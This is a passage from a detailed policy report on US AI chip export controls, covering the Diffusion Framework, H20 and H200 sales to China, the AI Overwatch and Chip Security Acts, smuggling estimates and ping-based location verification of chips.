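News reports therefore usually gave the quota as 50,000 chips. But a quota set in TPP covers fewer chips as chips get faster. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same quota would have covered only about 22,000 of them. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on shared standards could double its quota, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

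Running at a third of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days. The quota was therefore large enough for a middle-group country to train a leading model of early 2025, but only if the country put three years' supply of chips into one data centre and used them for nothing else.

Small orders did not count towards the quota. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. This exception saved universities and hospitals much paperwork, but it was the scheme's most obvious weakness. Thirty buyers in one country, each ordering the maximum, could have imported more in one year than the national quota allowed in three, and BIS would have had to work out whether the buyers were really separate.

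### Trusted data centres and model weights

An operator that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", a status that let it import chips without a licence for each shipment. The Framework offered two versions:

- A **universal** authorisation was for companies based in an allied country, such as Microsoft or Google. They could build in the middle group as long as at least 75% of their AI computing power stayed in allied countries and no more than 7% went to any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of it at home. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have put up to 70,000 of them in India.
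- A **national** authorisation was for companies based anywhere outside the embargoed group. Each could build up to about 5.06 billion TPP in a given country by the end of 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.

In return, operators had to report to BIS and meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff and suppliers. They had an extra year to meet some of the security requirements, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). These authorisations made the Framework less rigid than it would have been with the 50,000-chip quota alone, since a single approved company could import six times as many chips as all of a country's unapproved buyers combined.

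The Framework also restricted the export of AI models, which The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called the first controls of this kind. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the recipient was a company from an allied country that met the security conditions. The control exempted models with published weights and any model trained with less compute than the largest published one, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. Exempting published weights made some sense because anyone could already download them, but it also meant that a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which would make them available to everyone, including users in China.

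A foreign cloud customer could have got around the control on weights by training a model on rented American chips and then exporting it. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists a new "red flag" for cloud providers whose customers might do this. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding a violation.

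### What came from research, and who objected

Several of these provisions resemble published proposals. A national quota is a clear example of what Sastry and colleagues called allocation in their 2024 report. The questions for cloud customers resemble Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme. A 2024 RAND study examined how to protect model weights from thieves and foreign intelligence services, and the Framework's storage rules addressed some of the same problems. The 10²⁶ threshold was the same as the one in Biden's executive order.

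Unlike the rules proposed in most of this research, the Framework placed no new duties on an American company that trained a dangerous model at home. The day after the Framework came out, Heim (2025) asked in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a "U.S.-led global artificial intelligence ecosystem". That goal was closer to the aims of the security analysts than to those of the researchers who had wanted rules for every developer.

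Anthropic defended the Framework and asked the government to tighten it, in particular by lowering the 1,700-chip exception, which it thought smugglers would exploit. The Framework also stood to hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia and Oracle, which earned money from selling and hosting chips abroad, attacked the rule before BIS published it, arguing that it would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft accepted the security standards but wanted the quotas dropped, because they left customers in the middle group unsure of getting chips when they needed them.

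Foreign governments objected to the ranking itself. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, although goods move freely among all of them. In *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, Oktay warned that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" based on how willing each country was to side with the United States against China.

The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in 2025, when China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. Microsoft's objection was stronger, because the security standards addressed diversion and theft directly, while the quotas also limited buyers who had done nothing wrong. Without quotas, however, the government would have had to judge every large buyer individually, and BIS did not have enough staff for the licences it already handled.

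### Withdrawal before anyone had to comply

The Framework took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised clients to prepare, because the policy reasons behind the Framework would still matter to Trump's officials. Those officials wanted to keep chips from China but did not want to ration them for everyone else.

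In the week of the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and his administration was discussing a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import as many as 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the rule's basic quota would have allowed over three years.

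The government withdrew the Framework so early that nobody knows whether its quotas would have reduced smuggling or whether countries in the middle group would have turned to other suppliers. The government then negotiated with each country separately, which gave it more freedom to bargain but left buyers without a published standard to meet.

### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

The administration's policy on direct sales to China changed several times in a year. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

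Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, thinks they more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for a better chip. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has almost seven times the H20's processing performance.

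David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for a ban to give Huawei a protected market. Khan and Flynn gave similar advice in 2020, except that they would have barred sales to military buyers and restricted chipmaking machines first.

BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now decide case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, rather than presume refusal, if the exporter met several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the exporter had to certify that its customer had procedures to keep the Chinese military from using them. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States. A separate 25% tariff gave the Treasury a share of the proceeds.

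Khawam puts the resulting limit at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Since an H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, China could have bought about 18 times as much computing power as the Framework's basic quota would have given India or Poland over three years.

Janet Egan, who had proposed in 2023 that cloud providers check their customers, was among the critics. She and James Sanders, both at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that a buyer could move the chips once they were inside China, and that the most likely buyers had known ties to the military. Egan's original scheme relied on the provider being able to cut a customer off, which a certificate from a company in Shenzhen does not make possible. Chris McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no export policy could be permissive,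 enforceable and safe at once, and wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries that only restated the existing licence requirement. Those subsidiaries could still rent restricted chips until the November rule.

Sales have stayed far below the January limit. The Chinese government gave large technology companies conditional approval to import chips but reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips too, and US conditions delayed shipments further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter.

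### How much compute Chinese developers have

Chinese developers have said that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's AI models, said that American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours" (10 to 100 times as large), as quoted in FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Lin added that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

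FDD Action lobbies for tighter controls and chose quotations that support its position, and a Chinese executive may have reasons to ask publicly for more chips. But the companies' actions are consistent with the quotations. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could tighten the rules. Khawam's figures imply that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, less than a third of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

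The controls are only one cause of the shortage. Alibaba announced in early 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending about $80 billion in a single year. Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. The controls explain much of the shortage before that summer but less of it since.

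### How good Chinese models are

DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and led many people to conclude that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning for R1 had cost about $294,000, in addition to the roughly $6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on.

That conclusion went too far, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. R1's success is therefore evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule, but only weak evidence about the stricter limits that followed. The low figures also exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments and the cost of buying its chips. DeepSeek's later progress was slower. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's.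 When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, it acknowledged in its technical paper that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

Even so, the gap between the best models is small. Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model with downloadable weights, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed by six. The lag varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading American companies have not released. But there is no sign that the gap between publicly available models has widened since R1.

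A three-month gap is much smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so if compute were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be 17 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be almost three years behind. A three-month gap corresponds to only about a 1.5-fold difference in compute. Lin was comparing total computing power, not single training runs, and a company with a small stock can put a large share of it into one good model. That leaves less for experiments and for serving users, where Lin said the shortage caused problems.

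American officials offer another explanation for the small gap, distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this with American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official in its November report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, who called distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

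The amount of data involved makes the official's claim plausible for some skills and unlikely for others. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, which is too little to replace pre-training. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason, so 16 million good examples could help a great deal in training after pre-training.

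Distillation also affects what can be inferred about chip controls from the three-month gap. A Chinese company that trains a model on Claude's answers benefits from compute that Anthropic paid for, and no chip rule prevents that. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, the controls have set back Chinese developers' own progress by more than three months. If efficient methods are the main reason, the controls may have encouraged the work that offset them, as Hwang warned in 2018. The public evidence does not show which matters more. It does suggest that the controls have had a large effect on the amount of compute in China and a much smaller one on the quality of its best models.

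### The AI Overwatch Act

Before the H200 decision, members of Congress had tried to limit chip sales. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips before companies could export them. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the act to the Diffusion Framework and argued that it would hurt American chipmakers. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

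Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act that December. The committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in April. The House committee's text has two levels:

- **Chips of the H200's class.** The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing a sale to China or another country of concern, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it.
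- **More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.** The department would have to refuse every licence. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the ban would last at least two years.

Congress has reviewed arms sales in much the same way since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, but Khawam notes that none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto the resolution. Reviews have had more influence when committee leaders object informally before the official notice. For chips, the outright ban would therefore matter more than the review.

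The bill would also address two weaknesses in the older rules. It sets limits on memory bandwidth as well as processing speed, so it might cover the H20, which the 2023 limits missed. The department would also have to refuse any chip at the H200's level that was first marketed after 1 January 2026, so companies would have little reason to design new chips just below the ban. The bill would also revive part of the Diffusion Framework by letting trusted American cloud companies deploy chips in most countries without individual licences.

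Sacks agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. *Say no to veto*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that a ban would cost American companies revenue they need for research and help Beijing promote its own chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Chipmakers profit from Chinese buyers and AI developers compete with them, so both have a commercial interest in the debate.

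### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

In July 2026 senators added the AI Overwatch Act to a package of amendments for the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that this version of the AI Overwatch Act shortened the Blackwell ban to 18 months. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Because they opposed the war in Iran, Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill that month, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

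The chip measures gained support in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was forming in Congress to limit chip exports. The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips.

Jensen Huang was back in his post, with President Trump's support, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he acknowledged that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any or broken export rules. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it seemed to inspectors that Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box.

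As of 5 December 2026, the three chip measures are not law. AP's report on the hearing describes the Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts as bipartisan bills. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill, and that Tim Scott, whose approval was the last they needed, gave it on the day of the hearing. The version under discussion keeps the 18-month Blackwell ban and the 30-day review, and adds language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act by replacing a complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. They expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it.

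## Locating chips after sale

An export licence covers a sale, but the chips can be moved elsewhere afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no direct way to see where an exported chip is, although early researchers thought governments could count chips and keep them from particular buyers. BIS relies on trade data, tips, intelligence, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits to foreign buyers. The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill that Congress was negotiating in early December 2026, would add regular checks.

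Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that two features of the chip trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US agents have few chances to stop a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it.

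### How many chips reached China

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest published figure is the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many of these chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

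Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips both where they leave legitimate supply chains and where they reach users in China, then combined the results.

For the export end, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

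For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise, and American reporters had found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers that year, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

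The detection rate matters most at the export end. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI considered that range of rates plausible, so its final estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
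| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. The estimates differ more in total computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that a larger share of the chips were recent models.

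None of the three counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Prosecuted and suspected cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and other defendants with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically identifies only $510 million worth as shipped to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips. The defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article. These tricks would fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers.

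The evidence is firmer for a much smaller case, in which Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty. Its plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. One of the smallest cases in Epoch AI's list involves a college student with six older A100s.

The second-largest entry in Epoch AI's database, which is not a prosecution, concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as missing or possibly diverted. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the database's allegations. Epoch AI's export-side estimate allows for the doubts about both cases, but it would still change considerably if either investigation cleared the companies' customers.

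Trade records are a separate source of evidence. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced how restricted Nvidia chips probably reached China, using Chinese government records, corporate data and Southeast Asian customs data. Some went to Chinese universities, and others passed through Southeast Asia. Kondi concluded that chips were still arriving in September 2026, six months after the Super Micro charges.

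Governments have therefore restricted chips without being able to count them after sale. The restrictions did raise costs for buyers of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI notes could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But the high end of the best estimate of smuggling is more than five times the low end, so officials cannot tell whether a new enforcement measure has reduced smuggling or only made it harder to detect.

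### From chip registries to operating licences

In a 2023 CNAS working paper on preventing AI chip smuggling, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald judged that the volume of smuggling was still fairly low but expected larger operations to follow. They proposed a registry of chip owners and random inspections to check it. By CNAS's own estimate for 2024, their forecast proved right within a year.

The next proposals relied more on the chip itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposed introducing "on-chip governance" for data-centre AI chips in stages. A firmware update could first give exported chips an operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence, as an extra precaution for sales to places where diversion was likely. Chipmakers would then make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to alter one would leave lasting marks for an inspector to find. Later generations would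 be closer to tamper-proof.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* the same month. It examined renewable chip licences and limits on fast connections outside a fixed group of chips, both of which the joint report by Sastry and colleagues also discussed. In RAND's version of licensing, the owner could load a signed licence without connecting the chip to the internet. RAND suggested that these features could justify exempting chips from export controls, since a smuggled chip would be of little use once its licence expired.

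That offers chipmakers something in return for the extra work. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, cautions that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relaxed any controls. It suggests that the hardware is more likely to help prevent new controls on third countries, if chip owners there could prove cheaply that they still had their chips. Location verification would let them do this without giving anyone the power to switch the chips off.

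### What a ping can prove

GPS is a poor way to find a chip indoors, and its owner could feed it a false signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favoured measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. This is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Ping-based location verification works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
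2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, as in remote attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time the exchange took.
4. The time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no message can travel faster through the cable:

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

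If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the message spent at most 5 in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 km of cable away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, though it could easily be in southern Malaysia. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Because the reply depends on a random number sent by the server, nobody can prepare it in advance and leave it on a machine nearby.

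A fast reply narrows down a chip's location much more than a slow one. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a badly connected data centre in Malaysia or from one in Shenzhen. Using more servers helps, because the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each one, but it helps less near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule China out. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that smugglers could deliberately put chips near borders.

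A smuggler can also keep chips offline. They then stop responding to the server, which is a reason to investigate but could also result from a broken connection or a chip being in storage. Officials would notice a missing response only if they had a list of the chips that should respond, which is why IAPS recommended combining the checks with a central registry. The registry would record who should have each chip, and the ping would test whether the record was still plausible.

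The ping locates the key that signs the reply, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. Having to steal keys one chip at a time would still make smuggling tens of thousands of chips slower and more expensive. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

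Even perfectly accurate location data doesn't identify a chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location data also doesn't show what the chip is computing. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to address the first problem through customer checks, so location verification would complement that rule rather than replace it.

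### Inspections compared with pings

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, companies' inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS and pings. They argued that a useful method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. They recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that met the criteria.

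An inspector can open a server and examine the chip, which a ping can't do. But the visit is expensive and its result holds for only one day, while a landmark server can repeat its check as often as officials like. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

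This is a strong result about which of the two to buy first, but it doesn't show how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise said the checks would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody could know how many smugglers would give up.

The cost estimates also depend on how large and secure the system is. IAPS had estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to the R Street Institute, CSET's version would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. Spread over three years, $1 million would pay about $8,500 a year for each of 39 servers, but less than $700 for each of 500. That budget looks feasible for a small network but far too small for a large one that has to withstand attack.

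CSET considered three places to put the signing function. Ordinary software is the cheapest option but the easiest to defeat. New hardware is the most secure but would not cover chips already in use. CSET chose firmware as a compromise. This approach relies on the secure enclave in recent Nvidia chips, but some restricted chips lack one.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that opening a communication path to the enclave would undermine the protection it exists to provide. That overstates the risk, because the enclaves already send signed reports to distant customers. But a flaw in new firmware could affect many chips at once. The landmark servers would also be a new target, since an attacker who flooded them with traffic could make honest owners' chips appear to be missing.

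### How the Chip Security Act changed

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that month with Foster as a co-sponsor, left out the startup restriction. The act defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism.

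Later versions gave examples. A draft among the House Rules Committee's documents added on-site audits. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed on 26 March 2026 also named pings. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted that the Super Micro indictment, a week earlier, had given the bill new urgency. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for the defence bill. It counts any of these as a mechanism:

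- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- another method that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The department would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a signed statement from Microsoft but require pings from a little-known reseller in Malaysia. That would be a sensible use of limited staff, but a reluctant department could use the same freedom to accept paperwork almost everywhere.

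The bill also became slower and less binding. Rehman compared the first version with the committee's:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | Rule within 180 days | Rule within one year | The rule "may include" this duty |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
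| Stronger mechanisms, if the department finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

If the June timetable became law this month, the basic requirement would start by December 2027. The department could take until the end of 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman blames the delay on pressure from industry. Chinese buyers will probably want newer chips by then, since Nvidia moved from the H100 to Blackwell and then to Vera Rubin in about four years.

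Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a smuggler time to move chips in or out before the inspectors came. This is a serious weakness after a case that allegedly involved dummy servers. Rehman further complains that the department is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, the pings would be much less useful, because officials could overlook a chip that never responded.

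The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, "geofencing" that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or physical changes to the hardware. Chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres are exempt. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. The text would not bring back the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

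### Nvidia's objections and China's response

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the bill, replied that pings would not reveal which models a chip was training or what data it used. Chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia nonetheless treats tracking and backdoors as one problem, because both could make foreign customers lose trust in the company.

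Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the House committee that July to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and first commission a study of whether they were feasible. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives, when asked in private whether the company could meet the requirements, had said, in effect, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

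Nvidia's own product makes it hard to sustain the claim that locating chips is infeasible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their GPUs in different data centres. According to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*, which relays a Reuters report, the software can show which country a chip is in, and Blackwell chips are the first to get it. However, smugglers have no reason to install the software, so it doesn't show that Nvidia can locate chips whose owners are trying to deceive the company.

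China objected even before any tracking was compulsory. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2025) discusses the accusation. Nvidia denied it and the regulator published no proof, but Beijing still cited security when it discouraged companies from buying the H20. Talk of tracking can therefore reduce Nvidia's sales, if only by giving Beijing a pretext, whether or not the chips contain backdoors.

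American agents had meanwhile been hiding location trackers in some chip shipments, as Reason (2025) noted in an article critical of export controls. These trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they follow the packaging or the server rather than the chip, and agents must choose the right shipment in advance.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that mandatory checks could lead buyers to prefer chips from countries such as France or Israel, even if these were no better technically. The risk is small while few companies make anything comparable to Nvidia's best chips, but it would grow as alternatives improved, or if the US government moved from locating chips to switching them off. Foster intends to propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, verified before it could connect. This would be close to the operating licences that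 CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024, and would be the kind of kill switch that Nvidia has warned its customers about.
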